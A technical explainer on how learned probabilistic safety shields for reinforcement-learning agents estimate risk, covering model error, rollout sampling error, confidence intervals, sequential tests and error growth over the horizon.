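# Statistical model checking and the uncertainty it adds to learned safety shields

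## What a learned safety shield has to estimate

A safety shield is software that checks each action an agent proposes and replaces or forbids those that are too risky. Most shields come from research on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect more reward. Such an agent has to try actions before it knows what they do, and some will be harmful. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) introduced shields to the field. Its shields ruled out violations of a safety rule altogether.

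Many tasks can't be done without some risk. A drone in gusty wind always has some chance of hitting a building, and a shield that allowed only risk-free actions would keep it on the ground. Probabilistic shields allow a small risk, so they need the probability that each proposed action leads to something unsafe. If engineers know exactly how the environment behaves, a computer can calculate this probability. Usually they don't, and the shield has to use a model learned from data. If that model is too large for an exact calculation, the shield simulates it many times and counts how often things go wrong, a method called statistical model checking. Learning and simulation each add error to the probability the shield uses.

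### States, actions and the probability of harm

The standard mathematical description of an agent's environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state s and action a, the probability P(s′ | s, a) of each possible next state s′. These probabilities form the transition model and depend only on the current state and action. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a drone on a grid. When the drone flies north from a cell next to a building, it reaches the next free cell with probability p, and the wind pushes it into the building with probability 1 − p.

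A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. Once the policy is fixed, the MDP becomes a process that moves from state to state by chance alone. Some of its states are unsafe, such as the cells in which the drone has hit a building. Rules about sequences of events can also be expressed in terms of unsafe states. In *RECREG*, a framework for shielding, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) use the Atari game Seaquest, where one of their rules requires a submarine that has picked up a diver to surface within 30 steps. The rule translates into a 31-state automaton that runs alongside the game and enters a forbidden state when the submarine breaks the rule.

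A shield has to estimate a reachability probability, which is the chance of entering an unsafe state within the next n steps, where n is called the horizon. Without a horizon, almost any small recurring risk adds up to certainty, and the shield would have to forbid nearly everything. Könighofer and colleagues suggest basing the horizon on the length of the mission, the battery life or the time a safety procedure takes.

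For a known transition model the calculation is short. Write r_k(s) for the probability of reaching an unsafe state within k steps from state s, under a policy that picks action π(s). In unsafe states r_k is 1 for every k. In all other states r_0 is 0, and each further step follows from the one before:

r_k(s) = Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) · r_{k−1}(s′), summed over all next states s′

The risk of a state is the average risk of its successors, weighted by how likely each one is. To find the smallest risk any policy could achieve, the computer takes the minimum over all actions at every step. This procedure, value iteration, is a standard method of exact model checking. It ends after n rounds and uses no random numbers, so the answer is correct up to rounding.

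If a robot falls with probability h at each step, regardless of what happened before, it stays upright through one step with probability 1 − h and through 30 steps with probability (1 − h)^30. Its probability of falling within 30 steps is therefore 1 − (1 − h)^30, which is 0.086 when h = 0.003. If the operator accepts a fall probability of at most 0.10 over the 30 steps, the robot meets that limit, but would exceed it if h were just over 0.0035.

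### One decision of the shield

A shield decision for this robot runs as follows.

1. The task policy, which is the policy that pursues reward, proposes an action: walk on.
2. The shield estimates the probability of reaching an unsafe state within the horizon if the robot takes this action. Here the correct value is 0.086.
3. The shield compares the estimate with the risk limit, 0.10.
4. If the estimate is within the limit, the robot walks on. If not, the shield substitutes an action from a backup policy, which pursues only safety. For the robot this might be standing still.

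Some shields go through the second and third steps for every available action in advance and give the agent a list of permitted actions. These shields need the same estimate.

That estimate also depends on what the agent does after the proposed action. Könighofer and colleagues assume the safest possible behaviour from then on, so an action passes as long as a sufficiently safe way of continuing remains. RECREG assumes that the agent follows the backup policy, which is the one the shield can actually put in charge. In *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (AMBS), Goodall and Belardinelli (2023) simulate the task policy instead. The resulting estimates can differ widely. For example, approaching a bend at speed carries little risk if the driver then brakes, but a great deal if the driver keeps accelerating. A shield that assumes the safest continuation allows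 the approach and relies on later checks to force the braking. The robot's formula describes 30 steps of uninterrupted walking, so it corresponds to the AMBS design.

If every action exceeds the limit, the shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) permits the safest action and any others within a set margin of it.

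### Exact checking of a known model

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) introduced this kind of probabilistic shield. In one of its test cases, Pac-Man, the ghosts move at random with given probabilities, and the unsafe event is getting caught. A model-checking program computes the lowest achievable probability of getting caught within ten steps for each position and possible move, and the shield looks up these values during play. The model needs to include only the features that affect safety. Leaving out the dots that Pac-Man collects shrinks the model of one maze from about 10^50 states to about 10^12, which the team then processed in pieces of roughly a million states. The largest maze still took about six hours to compute.

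In the smallest maze, with one ghost, the shield raised the share of games won during training from 4% to 84%. In the largest, with four ghosts, the agent won no games with or without the shield. Even an exact ten-step calculation leaves out anything that happens later, and Jansen and colleagues explain that ten steps is too short a horizon to keep Pac-Man from being encircled when there are three or four ghosts.

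Jansen and colleagues' main rule for blocking actions compares the risk of each action with that of the safest one available. A strictness setting between 0 and 1 determines how much riskier an action may be. At 1 only the safest actions are allowed, at 0 all are, and at 0.5 an action may carry up to twice the risk of the safest. For example, if the safest action has a risk of 0.30, the shield at 0.5 permits risks up to 0.60. They chose a relative rule because every action is dangerous in some positions, and a fixed limit could leave the agent with no permitted action. However, only a fixed limit supports a claim such as "the risk is at most 0.10". Jansen and colleagues mention a fixed limit as a more conservative variant, and Könighofer and colleagues later build their definition on one.

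The calculation itself adds no statistical error, because the transition probabilities determine the reachability probability and a second run gives the same number. Jansen and colleagues write that the validity of the results "only depends on the quality of the model". Model quality already mattered in their own experiments, because they obtained the ghosts' probabilities by watching ghosts in small mazes and counting their moves, so the known model is an idealisation even here.

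### Learning the model from data

Brorholt and colleagues point out that exact model checking requires a fully specified MDP, which typical applications of reinforcement learning do not supply. The obvious remedy is to count. If the agent took action a in state s 1,000 times and arrived in s′ 120 times, the learned model sets the probability of s′ to 0.12. In general,

P̂(s′ | s, a) = (number of observed moves from s to s′ under a) / (number of times the agent took a in s)

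Suppose the robot's true h is 0.004. Its probability of falling within 30 steps is then 0.113, so the shield should stop it. The operator does not know h, so she watches the robot for 1,000 steps and sets it upright after each fall. The robot falls four times on average, but in 43% of such trials it falls three times or fewer. Three falls give an estimated h of 0.003. Exact model checking then computes a risk of 0.086, and the shield lets the robot walk. This is a false acceptance, meaning that the shield has allowed an action whose true risk is above the limit. The model checker's calculation was correct for the estimated h, and the error came from the estimate.

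The reachability probabilities in the learned model and the real environment differ by the model error, which here is the gap between 0.086 and 0.113. A per-step error of 0.001 has grown to 0.027 over 30 steps.

Counting is even less reliable when events are rare. A robot with h = 0.003 has a 55% chance of completing 200 steps without a fall. If it does, plain counts give h = 0, and the shield computes a risk of zero for any horizon. The simplest estimator that Brorholt and colleagues use can prevent this by adding a small artificial count to every outcome that the environment is known to allow. With one extra count for each of the two outcomes, 200 steps without a fall give h = 1/202 and a 30-step risk of 0.14, so the shield stops the robot even though its true risk meets the limit.

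In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) argue that statistical errors in single estimates of transition probabilities compromise the shield's guarantee. They instead use a robust MDP, which holds a set of possible transition probabilities. With either approach, more data help only if the model describes the right things. Könighofer and colleagues stress that every guarantee is relative to the model, and that a shield cannot make up for a vision system that misclassifies an obstacle.

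### Simulation in place of calculation

Exact checking takes more computation as the model grows. AMBS learns Atari games from raw screen images and uses a neural network as its transition model, and checking all the states of such a model exactly is infeasible. The shield instead simulates paths, called rollouts. Each rollout starts from the current state and alternates between drawing a next state at random from the learned model and letting the policy choose the next action, up to the horizon. After m rollouts, the shield uses the fraction that entered an unsafe state as its estimate of the probability of entering one within the horizon.

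Suppose the shield has a perfect model of the robot with h = 0.003. On average, about 43 out of 500 rollouts end in a fall. One batch may contain 37 falls, for an estimate of 0.074, and the next 52, for an estimate of 0.104. A shield that compares these estimates directly with the limit would permit the walk the first time and forbid it the second, although the robot has not changed. The decision changes because of sampling error, the difference between the estimate from rollouts and the reachability probability in the model that the shield simulated.

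Let p be the true reachability probability, p̂ its value in the learned model and p̃ the estimate from rollouts. Then

p̃ − p = (p̃ − p̂) + (p̂ − p)

where the first bracket is the sampling error and the second the model error. The shield has only p̃ to go on. More rollouts bring p̃ closer to p̂ and cost computing time. To bring p̂ closer to p, the agent needs more observations of the real environment, and any of those may be a step on which the robot falls. Past a certain point, further rollouts produce an ever more precise estimate of the wrong number.

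RECREG separates model error from sampling error, because the same shield can run with or without each of them. Its Exact mode takes the transition probabilities as known. Its ModelBased mode learns them by counting and then checks actions either exactly or by rollouts. Goodall and Belardinelli prove that if the learned model is close enough to the environment, in a sense they define, exact checking permits only actions within the limit with probability 1, while checking by rollouts does so with probability at least 1 − δ. Here δ accounts only for simulation error, and data can establish that the learned model is close enough only with high probability. The AMBS paper also includes a theorem on rollouts in the true model, where sampling error is the only error.

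### Risk limit, tolerance and failure probability

The risk limit, Δ, is the highest reachability probability at which the shield should allow an action. The operator sets it by deciding how much actual risk to accept. With Δ = 0.10, the operator accepts up to one fall in every ten 30-step walks, even if h is known perfectly.

The tolerance, ε, is the largest estimation error that the guarantee allows for. AMBS permits an action only if the estimated risk is at most Δ − ε, so if the estimate is off by no more than ε, the true risk of a permitted action cannot exceed Δ. For the robot, ε = 0.01 puts the threshold at 0.09, and a correct estimate of 0.086 passes. With ε = 0.02, the threshold drops to 0.08, and the shield stops the robot even though the estimate of 0.086 is correct. In their Atari experiments, Goodall and Belardinelli set Δ to 0.1 and ε to 0.09, so the backup policy took over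 whenever the estimated risk exceeded 0.01.

The failure probability, δ, is the probability that the error exceeds ε because the rollouts or the training data were unrepresentative. With δ = 0.05, this may happen in up to one check in twenty, and the guarantee does not limit how large the error then is. An estimate that is far too high does not reduce safety, since it leads only to a needless stop. So δ limits the probability of a false acceptance and is not the probability that the robot falls. For a single check, the shield has a probability of at least 1 − δ of not permitting an action whose true risk exceeds Δ. This guarantee relies on a threshold that depends on the tolerance, ε.

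The literature has no common notation for these quantities, and the same letter can mean nearly opposite things.

| Work | Symbol for the risk limit | Meaning of δ |
|---|---|---|
| AMBS, Goodall and Belardinelli | Δ | failure probability |
| RECREG, Goodall and Belardinelli | ε | failure probability |
| Könighofer and colleagues | ε | – |
| Brorholt and colleagues | θ | failure probability |
| Hamel-De le Court and colleagues | p | confidence, so a high value is good |
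| Jansen and colleagues | λ, in the fixed-limit variant | strictness relative to the safest action |

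## How sampling estimates a reachability probability

Suppose for now that the model the shield simulates is correct, so that sampling error is the only error.

### Rollouts as coin tosses

A rollout either enters an unsafe state within the horizon or stays safe. With a fixed policy and a fixed starting state, every rollout has the same probability p̂ of becoming unsafe. The rollouts are also independent, so the number of unsafe ones among m rollouts follows a binomial distribution with mean mp̂ and standard deviation √(mp̂(1 − p̂)). For 500 rollouts of the walking robot, the mean is 43 falls and the standard deviation is 6.3, so the earlier batches of 37 and 52 falls are both quite ordinary.

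The estimate p̃ is this count divided by m. Its standard deviation is √(p̂(1 − p̂)/m), which is 0.0125 for the robot, and halving it takes four times as many rollouts. The formula does not include the size of the model, which is the main attraction of sampling. In *Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes*, Henriques, Martins and colleagues (2012) used simulation to analyse a model with about 10^31 states in under two hours.

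A longer horizon does increase the computation, because a check takes up to m × n simulated steps. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) replaces the rollouts with an analytic calculation whose running time grows only with n. Checking still takes up most of the method's training time when the shield runs at every step.

### How many rollouts a tolerance requires

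The standard deviation depends on p̂, which the shield has to estimate. Hoeffding's inequality does not require knowing p̂, because its bound holds for every value of p̂.

Let X be 1 for an unsafe rollout and 0 for a safe one. The estimate is too high by ε or more exactly when the sum of all the differences X − p̂ is at least mε. For any s > 0, this is the same as saying that e raised to s times that sum is at least e^(smε). A positive random quantity reaches a level c with probability at most its mean divided by c. Because the rollouts are independent, the mean here is a product of m equal factors:

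P(p̃ − p̂ ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−smε) · (E[e^(s(X − p̂))])^m

Hoeffding showed that each factor is at most e^(s²/8) for any variable between 0 and 1. The exponent on the right is then −smε + ms²/8. It is smallest at s = 4ε, which gives

P(p̃ − p̂ ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−2mε²)

The same bound holds for estimates that are too low. Adding the two cases and requiring the total to be at most δ gives the sample size:

m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

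For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this is 3.689/0.0002, or 18,445 rollouts. With a horizon of 30 steps, each shield decision would take up to 553,350 simulated steps. A tolerance of 0.09, as in the AMBS experiments, requires only 228 rollouts. A shield only has to guard against underestimates, so it can replace ln(2/δ) with ln(1/δ), which reduces the 18,445 rollouts to 14,979.

### Exact binomial intervals

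Hoeffding's inequality applies to any quantity between 0 and 1. Each rollout produces either 0 or 1, so the binomial distribution gives a tighter bound. The Clopper-Pearson interval, which dates from 1934, is computed from the observed number of violations, k. Its upper end is the violation probability at which only a fraction δ/2 of batches would have k or fewer violations. Its lower end is the probability at which the same fraction would have k or more.

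After 43 falls in 500 rollouts, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval runs from 0.063 to 0.114. The Hoeffding interval, from 0.025 to 0.147, is more than twice as wide.

*Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) recommends the Clopper-Pearson interval for estimating probabilities and advises against Hoeffding's bound, also called the Okamoto bound. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, Clopper-Pearson needs at most 9,701 rollouts, while Hoeffding's bound needs 18,445. Clopper-Pearson needs the most rollouts when the estimate is one half, which *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) proves gives the widest interval. For an estimate near the robot's 0.086, about 3,100 rollouts would be enough.

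The shield can also use the interval to decide whether to allow an action. The action passes if the interval's upper end is at or below the risk limit, and fails if the lower end is at or above it. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, and a cautious shield blocks the action. Such a shield needs only the upper end to decide, so it can put all of δ there. After 43 falls in 500 rollouts, the upper end is 0.1095, so the robot has to stop. The estimate of 0.086 is correct, but 500 rollouts are too few to establish that the risk is below the limit of 0.10.

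### Stopping once the question is settled

Most actions have reachability probabilities far from the limit, so a few dozen or a few hundred rollouts are enough to show whether they are above or below it. Sequential tests use this by deciding after each rollout whether to continue. The best known is Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test (SPRT).

With Δ = 0.10 and ε = 0.01, the shield's threshold is 0.09. The test tracks how many times more likely the results so far would be if the probability of an unsafe rollout were 0.10 rather than 0.08, values on either side of the threshold. This ratio starts at 1. An unsafe rollout multiplies it by 0.10/0.08 = 1.25, and a safe one by 0.90/0.92, or about 0.978. The shield blocks the action when the ratio reaches 20 and permits it when the ratio falls to 1/20.

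The shield permits the action only after a sequence of results that is at least 20 times as likely if p̂ is 0.08 as if it is 0.10. If p̂ is 0.10, the shield therefore permits the action with probability at most 1/20, and if p̂ is higher, the probability is smaller. This bound holds even though the shield checks the results after every rollout.

The SPRT ends after about 150 rollouts on average if p̂ is 0.01, and after about 60 if p̂ is 0.30. For the walking robot, where p̂ is 0.086, it takes about 1,700 rollouts, and the shield stops the robot in roughly a quarter of checks. If p̂ is between 0.08 and 0.10, the test may give either answer. Budde and colleagues consider the SPRT sound only if this indifference region replaces the tolerance.

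Hypothesis testing returns a verdict without estimating the probability. Henriques and colleagues note that it is often faster than interval estimation, which finds the actual probability. A shield with a fixed limit can work with verdicts alone. The relative rule of Jansen and colleagues needs the probabilities themselves because it compares each action with the safest one available.

### When the stated confidence does not hold

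A 95% interval should contain the true probability in at least 95% of repetitions of the sampling, whatever that probability is. Budde and colleagues call a statistical method sound if it guarantees this. Many common methods reach 95% only on average over all possible probabilities and fall below it for some values, often those near zero.

The interval in most textbooks, the Wald interval, is p̃ ± 1.96 · √(p̃(1 − p̃)/m). If no rollout is unsafe, p̃ is 0 and the interval shrinks to the point 0. For a state with p̂ = 0.001, a batch of 500 rollouts contains no violation 61% of the time, and the shield would then report a risk of exactly zero with 95% confidence. Budde and colleagues measured the same effect in a small model where a rare path carried a large reward. With 500 rollouts, the 95% interval for the average reward contained the true value only about 39% of the time.

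Another error comes from recomputing an interval after every rollout and stopping once it is narrow enough. This is unsound even with Clopper-Pearson intervals, because the width of the interval depends on the estimate. If the first rollouts contain too few violations, the estimate moves towards zero, the interval narrows and sampling ends early. In a shield, this makes false acceptances more likely. With the Wald interval, sampling could stop after a single safe rollout, because the interval would then have zero width.

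One sound alternative is to fix the number of rollouts in advance, based on the worst case. The shield can also allocate part of δ to a rough estimate and use that to decide how many more rollouts it needs. A third method raises the confidence level for each check of the results so that the overall level is correct, but Budde and colleagues report that the required level becomes very hard to compute at around 100 to 1,000 rollouts.

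A survey of eleven statistical model checkers examined their default methods. Eight of the tools let the user set the number of rollouts. Five of those eight use a sound method, though three of the five use the wasteful Okamoto bound. Ten tools let the user set the tolerance instead, and only two of them do so soundly. UPPAAL SMC uses Clopper-Pearson intervals, which are sound for a fixed number of rollouts, but when the user sets the tolerance it recomputes them after every rollout, which is unsound.

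Budde and colleagues tested whether this matters in practice by running 44 benchmark problems 5,000 times each. The benchmarks concern expected rewards, such as average costs, rather than probabilities. A standard 95% interval fell significantly short of its stated confidence on 10 of the 44. Recomputing the interval until it was narrow enough raised that number to 16, and on the worst of these the interval contained the true value only 72% of the time.

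Even specialists have revised their advice on the Wilson interval with continuity correction, another textbook method. Meggendorfer and colleagues listed it among the methods that always reach the stated confidence. Budde and colleagues, a group that includes all three of them, later classed it as unsound because it can fall slightly short of that confidence when the confidence level is high and the probability is close to 0 or 1. They have since made Clopper-Pearson the default in their tool, MODES.

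### When no rollout is unsafe

Good shields spend most of their time in states where violations are rare, so the typical result of a batch is zero violations. This does not show that the risk is zero. The probability that m rollouts all stay safe is (1 − p̂)^m, which is at most e^(−mp̂). If p̂ is above ln(1/δ)/m, this is less than δ. After m safe rollouts, the shield can therefore claim with confidence 1 − δ that

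p̂ ≤ ln(1/δ)/m

For δ = 0.05 the bound is about 3/m, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. The exact value, 1 − δ^(1/m), is the upper end of a one-sided Clopper-Pearson interval. Hoeffding's inequality gives a far weaker bound from the same data.

| Rollouts, all safe | Exact upper bound, 95% confidence | Hoeffding upper bound, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.030 | 0.122 |
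| 500 | 0.0060 | 0.055 |
| 3,000 | 0.0010 | 0.022 |
| 30,000 | 0.00010 | 0.0071 |

The reason is that the factor e^(s²/8) from the derivation has to cover every p̂, so it allows for the largest variance a yes-or-no trial can have, 1/4. At p̂ = 0.001 the variance is only about 0.001, roughly 250 times smaller. Hoeffding's bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, while the exact bound shrinks in proportion to 1/m.

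With a risk limit of 0.001, a shield that uses Hoeffding's bound needs about 1.5 million rollouts before it can permit anything, even if all of them are safe. With the exact bound, 2,995 safe rollouts are enough, but the shield can't permit a state if even one of its 2,995 rollouts contains a violation. A state with p̂ = 0.0005 is at half the limit, yet only 22% of batches of 2,995 rollouts from it contain no violation. To permit such states reliably, the shield has to run more rollouts and tolerate a few violations.

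### Importance sampling and splitting

Estimating a small probability takes even more rollouts than bounding it. For a standard deviation of one tenth of p̂, plain sampling needs about 100/p̂ rollouts, or a million when p̂ is 0.0001. Importance sampling and splitting reduce this number by making violations more frequent in the simulation and correcting the estimate afterwards.

If a sturdier robot falls with probability 0.00001 per step, its 30-step risk is 0.0003, and only 14% of batches of 500 rollouts contain a fall. Importance sampling simulates an altered model, for example one with a fall probability of 0.05 per step, in which 79% of rollouts end in a fall. It weights each fall by the probability of its path in the original model divided by the path's probability in the altered one. A fall at the first step has weight 0.00001/0.05 = 0.0002, and a fall at the thirtieth about 0.0009.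 Safe rollouts count as zero. The average over all rollouts is again an unbiased estimate of 0.0003, and with 500 rollouts its standard deviation is about 3% of that value. Plain sampling would need about three million rollouts to match this precision.

Importance sampling requires the shield to compute the probability of each path in both the original and the altered model, and someone has to know which transitions to make more likely. A bad choice can give a worse estimate than sampling from the original model. If the altered model rarely produces the paths that contribute most to the risk, those paths get enormous weights when they do occur, but most batches contain none of them. The estimate is then usually too low, and the batch shows no sign of the error.

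A sound interval also requires a known upper limit on the weights. The robot's weights cannot exceed 0.0009, so Hoeffding's inequality, scaled to that range, gives 0.0003 ± 0.00005 after 500 rollouts. Budde and colleagues point out that some rare-event methods produce samples with no upper limit, and that no statistical method can guarantee its stated confidence for such samples.

Splitting divides the route to a violation into stages without changing the transition probabilities. Suppose a robot falls once its tilt passes 30 degrees, and has to pass 10 and 20 degrees first. If 5% of paths reach 10 degrees, 5% of those reach 20 and 5% of those reach 30, the probability of a fall is 0.05³ = 0.000125. The shield runs 1,000 rollouts to estimate the first fraction, another 1,000 from the states where paths reached 10 degrees, and another 1,000 from the states where they reached 20. The product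 of the three estimated fractions has a standard deviation of about a quarter of the true value. By comparison, 3,000 plain rollouts would produce about 0.4 falls on average.

Splitting needs a measure of how close a state is to danger and a simulator that can restart from a saved state. A robot that falls from a single slip, with no warning, passes through no intermediate stages, so splitting does not help. Neither method can find a violation that has probability zero under a learned model.

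### The policy inside the rollouts

All of these figures describe the risk only under the policy that chooses the actions in the rollouts. More rollouts make that estimate more precise, but they don't measure the risk under any other policy.

Suppose the robot falls with probability 0.003 per step while walking and 0.0002 per step while standing still. If the rollouts follow the task policy throughout, the robot walks for all 30 steps and the risk is 0.086. If they take one step and then hand over to the backup policy, which keeps the robot standing still, the risk is 1 − 0.997 × 0.9998^29, or about 0.009. With a risk limit of 0.05, a shield that simulates the task policy stops the robot, and one that simulates the backup policy lets it take the step.

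Both figures are correct. The higher one is the risk of walking for the next 30 steps with nobody intervening, and the lower one is the risk of taking one more step and then stopping. A robot that passes a check on the lower figure at every step can still walk all 30 steps, with a total risk of 0.086, so limiting the risk at each check does not by itself limit the risk of the whole run.

*Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) simulates the task policy throughout, as AMBS does. It can also use a safety critic, a neural network that predicts the cost after the last simulated step. This design triggers a warning when the task policy leads to danger, but it does not test whether the backup policy could still prevent it. A car heading for a bend may trigger the warning only once the bend is within the horizon, when it may be too late to brake.

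RECREG's rollouts switch to the backup policy after the proposed action, so the check covers what would happen if the shield took control at the next step. Model predictive shielding follows the same principle. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the backup policy as taking over if it could not recover from the state the proposed action leads to. If the model is right, the backup policy can therefore recover after any accepted action.

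The weakness of this design is that it depends on the backup policy. A poor backup policy makes safe actions look dangerous, so the shield blocks them. Goodall and Belardinelli show that their guarantee needs only a backup policy that is good enough from the initial states, and that the set of permitted actions grows as the policy improves. Blocking also reduces reward. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding* defines "recovery regret" as the expected reward lost when the backup policy acts in place of an optimal one, and argues that this loss can be substantial in earlier shields of its type.

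A shield could also estimate the risk of the policy that actually runs, which is the task policy with all the shield's interventions. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute this approach to an earlier method, Recovery RL, and criticise it as too conservative. The combined policy may take further risks later, so its estimated risk can exceed the limit even when the backup policy could still keep the agent safe.

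### Searching for the best or worst policy

Könighofer and colleagues define risk in terms of the safest possible continuation, but the shield has no ready-made policy for simulating that continuation. Exact model checking can minimise risk over the actions at every step, whereas a rollout needs a specific action before it can move to the next state.

Even small models have too many policies to try one by one. A model with 20 states and two actions in each has over a million ways to assign one action to every state. Picking the policy with the lowest estimated risk also biases the estimate downward. If 1,000 policies all have a risk of 0.086 and the shield runs 500 rollouts for each, the lowest of the 1,000 estimates will typically be around 0.05. The shield can correct for this by checking the selected policy again with fresh rollouts, but that does not show whether a better policy exists.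 Sampling policies at random has the same limitation. Meggendorfer and colleagues note that it comes close to the optimum only if good policies are common, and that it bounds the optimum from one side only.

Henriques and colleagues use a guided search for the worst policy, instead of trying policies blindly, to decide whether the probability of a bad outcome stays below a threshold under every policy. The search starts with random actions. After each batch of rollouts, it computes how often paths through each state-action pair ended badly and makes the worst actions more likely in the next batch. After several rounds, it fixes the worst action found in each state and tests the resulting policy statistically. If the probability exceeds the threshold, that policy is a counterexample. If not, the search starts again, and after enough failed attempts it returns "Probably True".

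A counterexample is a much stronger answer than "Probably True". One bad policy is enough to refute the claim, so a counterexample can be wrong only if the final test is wrong. The strength of "Probably True" depends on the chance q that a single search finds the worst policy. If q is 0.5, seven failed searches leave less than a 1% chance of having missed it, but if q is 0.05, it takes 90 to reach the same confidence. Henriques and colleagues prove that q is above zero, but the user has to assume its actual value.

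In an experiment on a model of 100 processes competing for a shared resource, the search found a policy with a violation probability of 0.987, close to the true maximum of 0.988. On some harder problems, some runs missed counterexamples that others found. In randomly generated models without regular structure, the best policies after five hours typically reached a probability of about 0.2, although the true maximum was above 0.6. A shield that used this search to estimate worst-case risk on those models would have understated it by a factor of about three.

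In *Statistically Model Checking PCTL Specifications on Markov Decision Processes via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Roohi and colleagues (2020) avoid assuming a value for q. They keep a confidence interval for every combination of state, action and number of remaining steps, and sample the most promising actions most often. The algorithm stops when the starting state's interval lies entirely on one side of the threshold. The intervals' failure probabilities add up. With 20 states, four actions and five steps, there can be 400 intervals, so an overall δ of 0.05 leaves 0.000125 for each.

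However, Wang and colleagues' proof does not establish the confidence they state. It uses Hoeffding intervals that are valid only when the number of samples is fixed in advance, but the algorithm recomputes the intervals as it samples and stops when the data look decisive. Budde and colleagues warn against this practice. All of Wang and colleagues' test runs returned the correct answer, which suggests that the intervals were wide enough to compensate for the error in those runs.

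In the tests, showing that some policy exceeds a threshold also took far less sampling than showing that none does. In a model with 20 states, the highest probability any policy could achieve was about 0.22. The algorithm needed 338 rounds of sampling on average to show that some policy exceeds 0.12, because finding one such policy is enough. Showing that no policy exceeds 0.32 took 9,353 rounds, because the algorithm had to rule out every policy.

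A shield often needs only an upper bound on the risk under the safest policy, which is easier to estimate than a bound on the risk under the worst. Any policy is at least as risky as the safest one, so if a fixed backup policy keeps the risk within the limit, the safest policy does too. The shield can estimate the backup policy's risk by ordinary sampling, but it will sometimes stop the agent needlessly when a better policy exists. Showing that the agent is safe whatever the task policy does would require bounding the risk under the worst policy, and failing to find a dangerous policy is only weak evidence that none exists.

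## How model error and sampling error combine in one check

Confidence intervals for rollouts bound only the sampling error. To limit the risk in the real environment, a shield must also bound the model error and combine the two bounds.

### Estimating transitions from visit counts

The number of times a particular next state follows an action is a binomial count, like the number of unsafe rollouts, so the same confidence intervals apply. But here every observation is a real step. If the robot falls 12 times in 4,000 steps, the estimate of h is 0.003, with a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval from about 0.0016 to 0.0052. Over 30 steps, that interval corresponds to a risk between roughly 0.05 and 0.15, so 12 falls are too few to decide whether the robot meets the limit of 0.10.

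Many actions have more than two outcomes, and the total variation distance summarises the errors in all their probabilities. Suppose a drone reaches the next cell with probability 0.90, drifts sideways with probability 0.07 and hits a building with probability 0.03, while the learned model has 0.92, 0.07 and 0.01. The absolute differences are 0.02, 0 and 0.02, and the total variation distance is half their sum, 0.02. The learned probability of any event at the next step is therefore within 0.02 of the true probability. For the robot, which either falls or doesn't, the total variation distance is the absolute difference between the learned h and the true h.

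### Transitions missing from the data

Plain counts gave h = 0 for a robot that had not yet fallen. In a large model, such false zeros can occur in many places. Suppose 400 state-action pairs each have one dangerous outcome with probability 0.001, and the agent has tried each pair 1,000 times. For each pair, there is a 37% chance that the agent has never seen the dangerous outcome, so on average the learned model is missing about 147 of the 400 outcomes.

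Artificial counts prevent these zeros, but they distort the model when nobody knows which outcomes are possible. Suppose any of 100 states might follow the current one, and all 200 observed moves led to the same state. Adding one count for each of the 100 states gives the observed successor a probability of 201/300, or 0.67. About a third of the simulated moves then go to states that the agent has never reached from the current one.

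Meggendorfer and colleagues describe how to learn from data which successors are possible. Their method requires a known lower bound, p_min, on all nonzero transition probabilities. The algorithm computes a confidence interval for the probability of each successor it has seen. Once the lower ends add up to more than 1 − p_min, the remaining probability is less than p_min, which is too small for another successor. (The paper gives the threshold as p_min itself, apparently a misprint, since a few observations would then be enough.) With p_min = 0.001 and a single observed successor, reaching the threshold takes 4,603 visits for 99% confidence. Without a known minimum, no amount of data can rule out another successor, because its probability could be arbitrarily small.

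A bound on the total variation distance can hold even when the model omits some successors. If the distance is at most α, the omitted successors have a total probability of at most α. The remaining question is how much harm an error of that size can cause over a whole rollout.

### How the error grows with the horizon

Let r_k(s) be the true risk within k steps from state s, and r̂_k(s) the risk in the learned model, both under the same policy. Each is an average over the next states, so the difference between them splits into two sums over s′:

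r_k(s) − r̂_k(s) = Σ [P(s′ | s) − P̂(s′ | s)] · r_{k−1}(s′) + Σ P̂(s′ | s) · [r_{k−1}(s′) − r̂_{k−1}(s′)]

The first sum is the effect of being wrong about the next step. Risks lie between 0 and 1, so this effect is at most α in either direction. The second sum is an average of the errors that remain with k − 1 steps to go, and an average cannot exceed the largest of them. The largest possible error therefore grows by at most α with each step. It starts at zero, which gives

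|p̂ − p| ≤ nα

This is a version of the simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning that dates from 2002. It overestimates the error at long horizons, because it lets the two models drift apart by a further α at every step even when they already have little in common. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, instead track the overlap between the two state distributions, meaning the probability that they share. At least a fraction 1 − α of the overlap survives each step, so after n steps at least (1 − α)^n is left, and

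|p̂ − p| ≤ 1 − (1 − α)^n

For α = 0.003 the two bounds compare as follows.

| Horizon n | Linear bound, nα | Overlap bound, 1 − (1 − α)^n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| 30 | 0.090 | 0.086 |
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| 300 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 0.95 |

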